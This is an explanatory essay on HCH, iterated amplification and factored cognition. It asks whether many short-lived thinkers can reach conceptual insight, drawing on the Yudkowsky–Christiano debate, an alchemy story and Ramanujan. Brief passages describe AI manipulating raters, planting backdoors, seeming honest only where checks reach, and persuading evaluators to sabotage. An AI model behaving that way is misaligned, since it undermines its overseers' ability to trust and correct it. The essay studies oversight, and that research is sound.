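# Whether conceptual insight can come from many bounded, short-lived thinkers

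## What is HCH, and why does it rely on short-lived thinkers?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised procedure for answering questions. A person works on a question for a limited time with help from copies of themselves, and each copy can call on further copies. The idea comes from Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post that he first put online in January 2016. Christiano works on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Nobody can build HCH itself, but some methods of training powerful AI aim to approximate it. In these methods, as in HCH, no part of the system thinks about anything for long, however large the whole becomes. Researchers disagree about whether such a system could come up with the new ideas that science depends on.

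HCH is a response to a problem in supervising AI models. Developers train models by showing them good answers or by scoring the answers they give, and a person can do neither for a task that is beyond them. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. Developers could instead use something easy to measure, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that optimizes heavily for that measure may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. It would be better to train on the verdict that a sensible person would reach after far more thought than anyone has time for. Christiano proposed HCH as a precise definition of that verdict.

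### Hugh and the machine

Christiano's definition starts with a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask another copy, and so on. The answers arrive instantly, so Hugh spends no time waiting for them.

This looks circular, and a reader commenting on Christiano's post asked how the recursion ever ends. It ends if Hugh behaves sensibly. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh cannot prove. Hugh sees that he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks the machine about each one. The copy who receives A is stuck too and splits it into smaller lemmas. The copy who receives the first of these proves it. The copies then pass proofs, disproofs and admissions of failure back up the tree. If every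 Hugh passed his question on unchanged, the tree would never end and nobody would do any work. The process is also wasteful, since thousands of copies in different branches may prove the same lemma. Christiano conceded a subtler defect. If the chain of questions never ends, more than one pattern of answers fits the definition, and someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

In this version, a copy answers one question and vanishes. Christiano later proposed strong HCH, in which Hugh can go back to a copy he has already consulted and can refer to copies in his messages to others. The non-profit research group Ought worked out how to keep track of these exchanges. In its *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Hugh writes to an agent labelled @1 and gets back a reply and a new label, @2, for that agent as it is after the exchange. He can continue with @2, or return to @1 and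 take the conversation in another direction. Labels can also stand for data, so a worker can pass on a pointer to a list of a million items, which nobody could read in fifteen minutes, and open a few entries at a time.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as reasonable, adds to HCH a shared memory that every copy can read and write. *Epistemology of HCH* notes that people have called the 2016 version "weak HCH" since this extension. Zhu reports that Christiano means the strong version when he writes just "HCH".

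### Amplify, distil, repeat

Iterated amplification is a way to approximate HCH with a real person and a real model, which Christiano and colleagues call H and X. Suppose H has to decide which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. She asks several copies of X which design would be more useful, what each would cost and what might go wrong, then decides after reading the replies. H and the copies of X form the amplified system. In a step called distillation, developers train X to give directly the answer that the amplified system reached through those steps. H then uses the improved X as her assistant, which makes the amplified system better, and the developers train X on the new answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version of the method as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering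 with access to M.

At first X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can still answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones, and X learns the harder answers in turn. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) describes amplification as adding an amount *a* to the system's ability and distillation as taking away an amount *d*, so a round is worth running only if *a* is larger than *d*.

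The team that X imitates grows fast. If each thinker asks two subquestions, X imitates one person working alone after the first round, a person with two helpers after the second (three thinkers in all), and a person with two teams of three after the third (seven in all). Each round doubles the total and adds one, so *n* rounds give 2ⁿ − 1 thinkers, and 100 rounds give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Yet answering a question in any round takes only one person and two calls to the model. H can also wait for the first reply before she chooses her second subquestion, so the imaginary team can work in sequence as well as in parallel. All of this assumes perfect imitation, but Christiano and colleagues claim only an approximation, if all goes well.

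The tree is used to train the model, but the finished model need not follow it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the model may learn to treat a problem as a whole, because cutting an interesting problem into independent pieces can be very inefficient. Later versions of the scheme move further from copying. According to Wei Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, people working on it now usually have reinforcement learning in mind for the distillation step, with the model rewarded for good answers.

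Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64. X had no answer key for whole problems and had to learn from how they were broken into smaller ones. It learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that broke the problems up, while ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. But a short program stood in for the human, H, so the result is good evidence that the training loop is stable but no evidence that people can break up the questions they care about.

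### Why each thinker gets a day

The definition of HCH doesn't specify how long Hugh may think. One commenter described HCH as a family of schemes that vary by person and thinking time. Ought's taxonomy gives each worker fifteen minutes, while Christiano has often talked in terms of a day. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), a critique printed with Christiano's replies, the reason is that developers could not collect enough training examples if each person had to work for a month.

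At one working day each, 10,000 examples, a number within the range of the toy experiments, would take about 40 years of labour, which 40 people could supply in a year. At a month each they would take more than 800 years of labour, and at a year each, 10,000. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more examples than the toy ones did. Developers also need a steady flow of fresh examples, because what H does depends on the replies she gets from X, and X changes throughout training. An example that took a year to make would show H working with an outdated version of X. The drawback of short examples is that, as Yudkowsky puts it, the method can only amplify abilities that someone can display in a day.

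Another reason to use short-lived thinkers is safety, and the relevant property is called myopia. A system that only has to answer the question in front of it has less reason to plan ahead, and much of what people fear from a powerful AI is long-range planning towards some goal of its own. Zhu describes the training target as the operator's immediate approval of each action, something like a mark out of five from a person who has just watched it. A model with that target gains little from an action whose benefits come next year. It can still draw up long plans, because myopia only restricts what earns it credit. If an operator wants a ten-year plan today, the system may write one, and it should drop the plan if the operator has second thoughts tomorrow. Myopia also doesn't guarantee that a large assembly of such systems is safe. In his replies to Yudkowsky, Christiano rejects the argument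 that a whole made of aligned parts must itself be aligned. He aims to add ability at each step without adding harmful optimisation, and he agrees that this is hard.

### The factored cognition hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes for a task, and you can delegate up to 100 pieces of it to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes by its own clock, but its answer reaches you instantly. Every copy can delegate to 100 copies of its own, and so on. Which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach? Ought calls dividing work in this way factored cognition. The factored cognition hypothesis is the optimistic answer that people can perform any task by repeatedly splitting it until one person can do each piece in a short time.

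This claim is about capability and doesn't imply safety. It could be true of a system in which thousands of blameless workers carry out a plan that none of them understands. If it is false, the system might be harmless but not very useful.

The hypothesis is also trivially true if taken too literally. Ought observes that workers who can delegate and pass pointers could run any computer program, including an AI far cleverer than they are, if each carried out a single step of a Turing machine, the simplest kind of general-purpose computer. But someone would first have to find that AI program, and the workers wouldn't understand what it was doing. The hypothesis is useful only if people can divide a hard problem because they understand what each piece is for.

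Zhu argues that many short-lived thinkers can produce difficult insights because these consist of chains of smaller, easier ones. Progress on a mathematical problem breaks down into thinking of possible approaches and trying each one. Thinking of approaches breaks down further into examining features of the problem and recalling whether anything similar has been solved before. A reader asked Christiano what ten levels of thinkers could manage if each had one day and ten questions to ask, which comes to about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. Christiano guessed that, with pointers allowed, they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic.

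Training requires less than this at any one step. Christiano and colleagues note that the amplified system only has to beat a single copy of X, and that a 10 per cent improvement would be enough. But improvement could stop when the system reaches a problem that dividing it up doesn't make easier. Other researchers dispute the assumption that this won't happen, and Ought later tested that assumption with human workers.

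### Insight, and four ways to be bounded

The problems most likely to cause such a stall are those that require conceptual insight, which means finding a new way to represent a problem that puts a solution within reach when the old way did not. In one standard puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the goal is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares. Trying out placements is an enormous search, though it is easy to divide among helpers. For example, one could take every case where the first domino is horizontal, and another every case where it is vertical. Anyone who thinks of the colours can solve the puzzle in a minute. The covering is impossible because each domino covers one black square and one white, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and only 30 of the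 other.

Enough helpers would also reach the answer, but none of their subquestions mentions colour, and their answer would hold only for this one board. The colour argument works for every board with an even number of squares along each side. Having an idea, checking it and understanding it are also separate tasks. In this puzzle, checking and understanding take no time once somebody has thought of colour. If a theory takes a year to learn, a worker might be able to verify one line of an argument on the first day without understanding what the argument is about.

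"Bounded" has several meanings in these proposals, and they are easy to confuse because most schemes impose more than one limit. A short life limits a thinker's time. Notes partly relieve this limit. In one of Ought's simplest schemes, a series of workers take up the same problem, each improving on the last one's partial answer. This works as long as each worker has time to read the notes and write new ones. A small context limits how much a thinker can see at once. Someone with a whole week may still have to view a hundred-page design one page at a time, and a language model can take in only as much text as its context window holds, however long it runs.

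Limiting the size of messages is a tighter restriction. In what Christiano calls low-bandwidth oversight, each person receives less than 100 bits of input, about as much as twenty random letters. This is meant to improve security, because some inputs could mislead or manipulate the person who reads them, and there are far fewer possible short messages than long ones. But a message that short can't convey a theory, however long the reader has to study it.

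The remaining limit is that the workers may not know the overall goal. In a 2018 progress update, Ought described the people doing the pieces as agents "who don't know the big picture". Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass round one another's phone numbers, none of them with any concept of the whole. Zhu gives an example of how this can go wrong, in which one group works out that more views would raise YouTube's revenue, and another group, which doesn't know why anybody wants views, delivers them by counting each one three times. Short-lived workers can still know the goal, since a manager can explain in a sentence what a project is for, but teaching a newcomer the ideas that the project depends on may take longer than the newcomer has.

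## Can a thinker who lives one day help build an idea that takes longer to learn?

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky's main example is about newcomers who run out of time before learning the ideas they need. He imagines agents that know arithmetic and little other mathematics. Each is bright enough to understand algebra by the end of a day, and then it stops running for good. There can be any number of these agents, and they can leave messages for one another. Yudkowsky asks how a system of such agents could ever invent Hessian-free optimization.

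Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, often millions of numbers, to reduce its error. It helps to know how the slope of the error changes as the weights change, but for a million weights this takes a table of a trillion second derivatives, called the Hessian. Hessian-free optimization gets much of the benefit without writing out the table, by calculating only how the slope changes along one direction at a time.

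Yudkowsky admitted that Hessian-free optimization had gone out of use by 2018. He picked it because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in a design. A second derivative on its own is like acceleration, so a clever novice can make some progress by thinking about a car. Even if a similar metaphor existed for Hessian-free optimization, he thought a person without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. The agents therefore have to learn the mathematics itself, but they have already spent their day learning algebra.

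### Workers who follow a program blindly

Yudkowsky ruled out one answer in advance: having each agent blindly carry out one step of a program. The agents could in principle run an artificial mathematician this way and copy out the result, but they would contribute only patience. He compared them to an immortal dog, which could do the same if somebody trained it to work the machine.

This matters for safety as well as for credit. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, and used him to argue that following rules isn't understanding. Yudkowsky uses the same example to point out that even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man inside can't use that understanding to order the dish he would like. HCH is attractive because sensible people make the judgments at every step. But if none of them understands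 Hessian-free optimization, none can tell whether the system is using it for good or ill, so their good intentions can't guide its use. The challenge is therefore to produce the invention from what the agents themselves understand.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post called people in the blind position "human transistors". The commenter's example was working out how to upload a human mind to a computer and run it 10,000 times faster, which would take at least as much reasoning as a competent scientist does in a year. That reasoning has to build new findings on old ones. The commenter argued that if no worker can hold the old findings, they must build up in the pattern of messages, as in an ant colony. The result would be a second mind, made of people, and nobody knows how to make such a mind safe.

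Christiano asked whether this meant that 100,000 scientists working one after another for a week each, about 1,900 years in total, couldn't match one scientist with a year. He could imagine them falling short on problems that need unusual creativity, or on concepts that a person has to handle by intuition, but not on uploading. There, people can divide up the possible approaches, the constraints on each approach and the observations that bear on each model.

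The commenter agreed that scientists with a week each could build on one another's work. Each might spend a day or two reading what the others had found and the rest of the week adding to it. But the commenter thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each, about 190 years of thought in total, could not do what one scientist does in a week, unless each acted as a simple component, like a transistor in a computer. Neither of them thought a short life was an obstacle in itself, but the commenter thought it became one when the reading took up all of it.

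### Spreading a theory over many heads

Christiano's most direct reply to Yudkowsky was that somebody should run the experiment. The literal example could not be tested, since no machine learning system in 2018 could develop new algorithms. He wanted Yudkowsky to say more exactly what he expected to fail. Christiano thought people could test things that looked to him even harder than inventing this method.

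Christiano also disputed the idea that one person has to hold a whole theory in their head. Suppose that, according to a theory, reality is the only object that satisfies constraints A and B. One person can handle A and another can handle B, and together they can answer questions about the theory although neither knows all of it. Yudkowsky had once given calculus as an example of knowledge that people can't divide this way. Christiano answered that anything people can formalise is easy to divide, and that intuition only helps them reach conclusions faster than they could by formal reasoning.

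Calculus does show what he means. Suppose a worker who knows only algebra has a card with the product rule, (*fg*)′ = *f*′*g* + *fg*′, where the prime marks a derivative. The worker sends *f* to one colleague and *g* to another, who differentiate them using their own cards, and then combines the replies. The answer will be right, and a fourth person can check it line by line, but none of the four needs to know that a derivative is a slope.

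But someone had to write the cards, and Yudkowsky asked about inventing a method. Christiano's reply explains well how workers could use and check an idea, but it is much weaker on how they would come up with one, which he leaves partly to search. He acknowledged that his approach also gives up some understanding. If workers only manipulate symbols, it is harder to tell whether a hypothesis just makes predictions or is itself a process that pursues some aim. He hoped that people could also divide up the work of inspecting the hypothesis.

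Some knowledge may never have been written down. Christiano credits Wei Dai with the most precise version of this objection. When a person practises a task, the connections in their brain come to encode a good method for it, and they can use that method only when they see a whole problem of the kind they practised on. For a scientist, this could mean holding an entire hypothesis in mind. Christiano agreed that workers who see only tiny messages can't use such a skill and would have to learn it again from scratch, with fresh data if it depended on facts about the world. He didn't think this defeated his proposal, because he wants a system that can learn such skills eventually, even if it inherits nothing. Yudkowsky doubted that people who never had the training could learn them at all, and Christiano's answer leaves that question open.

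### State that does not compress

Some long jobs pass easily from one worker to the next. In the simplex algorithm, a standard method for problems such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional needs, everything needed for the next step is in one table of numbers. A worker can carry out a step and hand on the table, and the next worker doesn't have to know how it was produced. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post contrasts this with searches whose state is "wide", where the searcher has to keep in mind the present position, the places already visited and a set of judgments about where to go next. In a board game, studying one line of play can change how a player sees another. If separate workers study the two lines and report only to the person who asked, neither can learn from what the other found.

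The commenter suspected that most creative problems in science and engineering are of this sort. A scientist might need a week to digest all the work so far and then vanish, leaving it to a successor who also needs a week, so the work would never advance.

Christiano answered that no single person has to carry the state, because many workers can each hold a piece. A worker who wants to know what happened on another branch can also have that whole branch run again as part of their own question. This would be impractical in a real laboratory, but he didn't think the waste mattered because the huge tree is imaginary and training only ever runs a small part of it. He called it an open question whether state can be spread out this way, and asked for an example of scientific understanding that can't be.

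Vaniver (2019) offers an approximate example from engineering. A person designing a car thinks about each part separately, then revises the parts after learning what the others require. Workers arranged in a tree find this hard because the people working on the engine and the people working on the body never talk. A manager could circulate a rough design and ask every branch to revise it repeatedly, but each worker would have to be able to read the design. If answers are limited to a page, no single worker can write a 300-page report. A worker could combine 300 pages written by others, but nobody would have read the whole report, and bad material could go unnoticed.

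A shared memory would help, and Vaniver thinks most human reasoning needs something like it, but it also lets workers influence one another in ways that are harder to oversee. The supporting example is a pioneer of electromagnetism whose loss of memory in later life badly reduced his output, even though he kept notes to make up for it. (The post names James Clerk Maxwell, but the description fits Michael Faraday.)

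### The alchemists' ceiling

The commenter who drew the line between a week and ten minutes recommended Scott Alexander's short story *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* (2017) to help with intuition. In it, a king's messenger asks a guild of alchemists to save a dying prince. The guild can't spare anyone, and one member uses arithmetic to explain why.

Suppose everyone studies for 70 years, a student learns ten times as fast as a master discovers, and nobody can add to the art before learning all of it. The founder does 70 years of research and writes it down. The next alchemist reads that in 7 years, has 63 left for research and leaves 133 years' worth of knowledge. The third reads for 13.3 years and brings the total to about 190 (the story says 200 because of a subtraction error). If the stock of knowledge is *K* years, the next generation raises it to *K* + 70 − *K*/10. The gain shrinks as *K* grows,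 and *K* never reaches 700, where reading would take the whole 70 years. The fiftieth alchemist has about five months for original work, and the hundredth has about a day. By the time of the story, spending a few weeks on the prince would set the guild back by generations.

Editors could double the ceiling to 1,400 years by rewriting the books so that students learn twenty times as fast as masters discover. But editors can only improve what they have understood, so they face the same limit, as do the people who train them.

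The ceiling on accumulated research is the length of a life multiplied by the ratio of learning speed to discovery speed. For workers who live one day, the story's tenfold ratio gives a ceiling of ten days' research. To accumulate a working year of research, about 250 days, they would need notes that teach 250 times as fast as the original research was done. This may be possible, since students learn in a year or two of calculus what took mathematicians generations to work out. Textbooks can save time by leaving out the dead ends, but someone deciding what to try next may want to know about them.

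The arithmetic also holds only if nobody can contribute before mastering everything. The alchemist grants that architecture is different, because one architect can work on walls and another on windows, and neither has to know the whole art before making a discovery. A reader of the story remarked that most fields that matter seem easier to divide than this alchemy, but wondered whether that was selection bias, since people might have made more progress in the fields that can be divided.

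### What catching up costs

The same trade-off appears on a small scale. In an example with invented numbers, a series of workers with *L* = 10 minutes each do a task that would take one person 45 minutes. Each worker spends the first *r* minutes reading what the others left, so the useful share of each worker's time is (*L* − *r*)/*L*. Ought later tried a similar set-up with human programmers.

| Reading time *r* (minutes) | Minutes left for work | Useful share | Workers needed | Total minutes spent |
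|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 80% | 6 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 9 | 90 |
| 8 | 2 | 20% | 23 | 230 |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 45 | 450 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | no number is enough | – |

If each worker spends 8 minutes reading, the job takes 23 workers and five times the labour, which an organisation with cheap workers might accept. At 10 minutes, the job is impossible however many workers are added, because reading leaves none of them any time for useful work.

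Assuming a fixed *r* is optimistic, because notes usually get longer as the work advances. Suppose each worker needs 2 minutes to read the task itself, plus a fifth of a minute for every minute of progress so far. The team's progress stalls near 40 minutes, where reading would take 2 + 8 = 10 minutes, all the time a worker has, so the team never finishes the 45-minute task. If someone writes summaries that take half as long to read, a tenth of a minute per minute of progress, the ceiling rises to 80 minutes and eight workers finish the task. Near the ceiling, a better summary can help more than adding any number of workers.

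How short a summary can be depends on what the next worker needs from it. A theorem with a twenty-page proof may take one line to state. A worker who only wants to use the theorem can skip the proof, but one who hopes to adapt the method to a new problem has to read all twenty pages. Dividing the task can also reduce *r*, if each worker has to read about only one part.

### Knowledge that speaks up

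The messenger in *Ars Longa, Vita Brevis* knows Caesar's histories almost by heart, but this has not made him Caesar's equal. He also doesn't think he could build a castle by carrying an architecture book with him, because for every wall he would have to search the whole book for what a builder should consider.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain works, has a picture of the mind that would explain this. He thinks of understanding as a vast number of small routines that mostly sit idle until certain cues trigger them to interrupt. For example, a programmer can get by with the false rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, because other routines flag the exceptions. One is triggered when the code includes a file path, and another when it draws something on the screen.

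Byrnes compares this to a team meeting where you sit quietly until a colleague proposes an idea you tried last week without success, and then you speak up. He sees factored cognition as more like presenting your report and leaving the room, so if something you know becomes relevant an hour later, nobody will hear it. For this reason he describes himself as cautiously pessimistic about the approach, though he thinks it is worth a try.

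Even a short note can record that an idea failed, but its author would have to foresee all the later moments when that failure will matter. A reader who doesn't see the connection gains nothing from having the note. Another participant in the same online discussion, making a different point, imagined an AI system that works on a problem for an hour, writes down everything it has figured out and passes that on to another system. This would save the information, but it wouldn't make anyone bring it up at the right moment.

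Strong HCH, in which Hugh can go back to copies he has already consulted, allows a brute-force fix. Whenever somebody has a new idea, Hugh could ask every earlier copy whether it bears on anything that copy learned. A thousand copies and a thousand ideas would require a million questions, which is feasible because the tree is imaginary. But this won't help if the idea takes more than a day to explain, because each copy would still have to understand it well enough to see the connection.

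### Which jobs can change hands

In a 2025 discussion of what language models would be able to do, Byrnes proposed a test for whether a task needs one person to stay on it. Suppose you fire Alice partway through a long task and replace her with Bob, a smart generalist off the street. If Bob can carry on smoothly after a short talk with Alice or a quick look at her notes, the task is one that people can tag-team, however long it runs. Byrnes expected language models to manage such tasks, but doubted that these would be enough for AI to transform the world. Someone who builds a company or a large piece of software usually learns hundreds of connected facts about who does what, which constraints apply and why the design is as it is. Bob could learn these over some months, but not in an afternoon. Byrnes thought that people are much better than the models at this slower learning, although the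 models absorb unfamiliar material faster in the first few minutes.

This test counts only knowledge that the newcomer lacks. A language model has already learned a great deal from the internet during training and doesn't have to read it again for each task. Yudkowsky's agents have so much to learn partly because they start from arithmetic, and copies of a working mathematician would start much nearer to Hessian-free optimization. Iterated amplification could in principle give later workers a more advanced start, since each round trains a new model on the previous assembly's answers, and the model might learn ideas that earlier workers took days to reach. The person, H, gets no such training and begins every working day with the same knowledge. If the model's ideas have become too advanced for her, she is like the man in Searle's room, who handles symbols he doesn't understand.

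One participant in the 2025 discussion thought that getting good at tag-team tasks might be enough to speed up AI research considerably. Thane Ruthenis, whose sceptical essay had started the discussion, asked how many real tasks are that clean. Ruthenis added that a task may look clean to someone who knows how it ends but be messy for the people doing it, because they have to decide at every handover what to keep and what to throw away. For example, Alice might be able to fit everything Bob needs on one page if she already knew what he would discover.

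## Can search and checking replace a flash of intuition?

Good notes can bring a short-lived thinker up to date, but they can't contain an idea that nobody has had yet. Some people get such ideas suddenly and can't explain how, so there are no visible steps to divide among helpers. Alex Zhu raised this objection in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), using the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as the example.

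### Ramanujan and the house numbers

In one story, a friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with *n* houses, numbered from 1. The house numbers on one side of house *x* add up to the same total as those on the other side. The street has from 50 to 500 houses, and the task is to find *n* and *x*. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the problem for streets of every length. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and it came to him.

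Helpers could answer the original question without any insight by dividing up the 451 possible values of *n*. The condition simplifies to *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and *n* = 288 works with *x* = 204, since both sides equal 41,616. But this search covers only the streets they try. The continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), which equals √2, covers them all. Cutting it off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29 and so on. Every second one, starting with 3/2, equals (2*n* + 1)/(2*x*) for a street that works, so 17/12 gives *n* = 8 and *x* = 6.

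A number theorist today could reach this by explicit steps, because the equation is of a standard type. Ramanujan's original work is a harder case. In his short life he compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. Zhu therefore accepts that explicit reasoning can verify the results. But Zhu knows of no later mathematician who reasoned as Ramanujan did, and sees no reason to think explicit reasoning could have produced the results in the first place.

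The lack of a second Ramanujan shows that his way of thinking is rare, but a slower method might still lead to the same theorems. The later proofs don't settle whether one could, because the people who wrote them already knew what to prove.

### What "epistemically dominate" means

The phrase in Zhu's title comes from Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019). Roughly, A epistemically dominates C if C's opinion adds nothing once you know A's. Suppose A thinks a conjecture is 90 per cent likely to be true and C thinks it is 20 per cent likely. If you trust A to have taken account of everything C knows, you will settle on 90 per cent. Christiano writes the condition as

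𝔼[*X* | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

Here 𝔼 stands for your expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's, and 𝔼² for C's. *X* is any quantity, and Φ is anything you might learn about what A and C believe. Whatever you learn about their beliefs, your best estimate of *X* is still the one you expect A to give.

This matters for safety because C may be the model that people are training. If C proposes a computer design with a backdoor, a supervisor who dominates C will know about the flaw. Christiano hopes that a large enough HCH can dominate any program of limited size. Zhu challenges this hope with the example of a theorem-proving AI that has intuitions like Ramanujan's. HCH would have to match those intuitions by explicit reasoning.

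In a later exchange, Christiano answered that a reasoner may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If Ramanujan has been right every time anyone could check, that is a reason to believe his next claim. Wei Dai objected that the record fits almost as well with the hypothesis that the source is right only where people can check, and that this hypothesis might deserve nearly half the probability. Christiano questioned that figure, and thought the hypothesis would be disastrous only if the source had an aim of its own and was telling the truth to win trust. His answer explains how HCH could use an intuition that another system already has, but HCH would still need a way to come up with new ideas itself.

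### Ten good ideas and a thousand bad ones

Christiano proposed that workers could imitate creative insight through search, by trying a great many proposals, perhaps of the kind people would naturally suggest, and evaluating each one. No single worker has to be inspired, but the evaluator has to recognise the right proposal.

Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 contains the insight and that workers make 100,000 proposals. They can expect about 10 good ones, and the chance of getting none is only about 1 in 22,000. But if the checker wrongly passes 1 per cent of bad ideas, it will pass about 1,000 of them. Even if it also passes every good idea, only about 1 per cent of the ideas it passes will be good. Making a million proposals would give ten times as many good ideas and ten times as many bad ones that pass.

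| Share of bad ideas the checker passes | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Chance that a passed idea is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 99% |

An idea that passes the check has an even chance of being good only if the checker passes bad ideas about as rarely as good ones occur. A second check with a 1 per cent error rate would cut the 1,000 bad ideas to 10, but only if the two checkers make unrelated mistakes. Copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 of the bad ideas would fool any copy, those 100 will pass however many copies check them.

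Rejecting good ideas does less harm than accepting bad ones. Even if the checker rejects nine good ideas in ten, more proposals can make up the loss. But they can't if the checker always rejects the same kind of idea, such as anything that looks strange at first.

The table is also based on the assumption that bad ideas pass only by accident. Christiano warned that a powerful search might turn up an attack on the evaluation process, such as an argument that persuades the reader to sabotage the project. In *Universality and security amplification*, he felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million randomly generated questions would include no successful attack on a careful person. He felt unsafe assuming this for 10³⁰ questions, and he didn't know where between the two numbers attacks would begin to appear. A search of 100,000 proposals is far below both numbers, but finding a very rare insight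 might require a search closer to them.

A commenter objected that brute force gives up speed. Christiano again replied that the tree is only imaginary, but he agreed that search only turns the problem of finding a good solution into that of evaluating solutions securely.

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, thinks brute force is the one thing HCH can't use, because a trained model could not imitate it. This is a serious objection if the good proposals have nothing in common. If they share something, a model can learn to make promising proposals more often than once in 10,000 tries, but it will have its own intuition, which its supervisors may not be able to explain.

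### What a checker can check

Formal proof is the most favorable case for search because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, and almost no false proofs get through. *Towards formalizing universality* gives the example of an automated mathematician that looks for proofs a proof checker will accept. Its owner can trust an accepted proof without knowing the mathematician's track record or whether the proof came from genius or blind trial.

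People can also check a proof in pieces. Harth gives an exercise in linear algebra whose solution includes the step λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this step without knowing what the exercise is about. Outside mathematics, experiments can check ideas in a similar way. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built AI agents that proposed ideas, tested them, and outperformed human researchers on one open problem.

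A correct result may still not be worth much, and a proof checker can't settle disputes about its worth. When Selsam and Commelin (2021) discussed the Ramanujan Machine, a computer search for conjectures about mathematical constants, Commelin complained that its makers had badly oversold their results.

Definitions are harder still to evaluate, because a definition makes no claim that could be false. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano recalls that modern cryptographers began by telling stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret. They arrived only gradually at precise definitions such as semantic security, which says, roughly, that seeing an encrypted message doesn't help an eavesdropper learn anything about its contents except perhaps its length. Short-lived workers could test a proposed definition by looking for attacks that it fails to rule out. If two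 definitions survived, the better one might be whichever led to more useful theorems, which nobody could tell at the start.

Choosing a research direction raises the same difficulty. Workers can check whether the first experiment succeeded, but a good direction may begin with several failures, and a bad one may begin with an easy success. The evaluator needs a sense of which failures matter, and researchers usually get that from experience.

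### Skills that only work on the whole problem

The mathematician G. H. Hardy said that a single look at Ramanujan's letters was enough to show that a mathematician of the highest class had written them. So recognising a good idea can also depend on training. If Dai is right that people can use a practised skill only on whole problems, dividing up the work may prevent them from using that training.

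Dai's example is translation. Someone who has read many French sentences alongside their English versions can translate a new sentence on seeing it, but may not be able to say how. If ten translators each saw only one word of the sentence, they couldn't use much of what each of them knows.

Christiano had earlier described an extreme case. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to find a string's value is to read it to the person at one bit per second. If each copy of the person lives for *N* seconds, the copies can find the value of any string up to *N* bits long. But they can't find the value of a string with *N* + 1 bits, however many of them cooperate, because the rule is random and the value of a longer string can't be inferred from the values of shorter ones. Real skills have patterns that other people might discover,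 so this example proves only that some abilities can't be divided, not that scientific insight is one of them.

Christiano noted that losing access to random bits would do no harm, since any other random bits would work as well. It would be worse if the rule held information about how to make accurate predictions, because a system without that information could lose out to one that had it.

*Universality and security amplification* proposes dividing tasks even though translation will get worse. Eventually the system may know no French and be able only to suggest consulting a dictionary. Christiano calls the person in this position an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still learn from the outside world, including from human experts, and build up missing skills such as French in a memory that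 the system keeps.

Dai doubts this in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), because understanding a request and deciding how to divide it may also depend on skills people can't put into words. Workers who see only fragments will often miss that a sentence is ambiguous and take it too literally. Dai also asks what such workers would contribute to relearning a skill if they can only follow instructions literally, since developers could train a model on the data directly. Consulting human experts brings back the original difficulty, because large questions might manipulate the expert and small ones won't draw out everything the expert knows.

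HCH could instead study a model that already has the intuition and work out why it succeeds. Christiano assumed that understanding a computation would take only a fixed multiple of the effort of running it. In a comment on Zhu's post, Dai saw no reason for this to hold, because the workers might have to untangle an obscure algorithm and develop new theory to explain it. A million-step computation would take 10 million steps to understand if the multiple were 10, but a trillion if the effort grew with the square of the computation's length. To understand a Ramanujan-like theorem prover, the workers might first need a good theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

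Another commenter suggested rejecting any computation that HCH can't understand within its budget. This might be safe, but it would also reject the ideas that made Ramanujan worth copying. Christiano replied to Dai that supervisors need to know which facts a model has learned, which is easier than understanding everything it does. He didn't claim to have solved the problem, and *Towards formalizing universality* identifies opaque computations that "just work" as his main worry.

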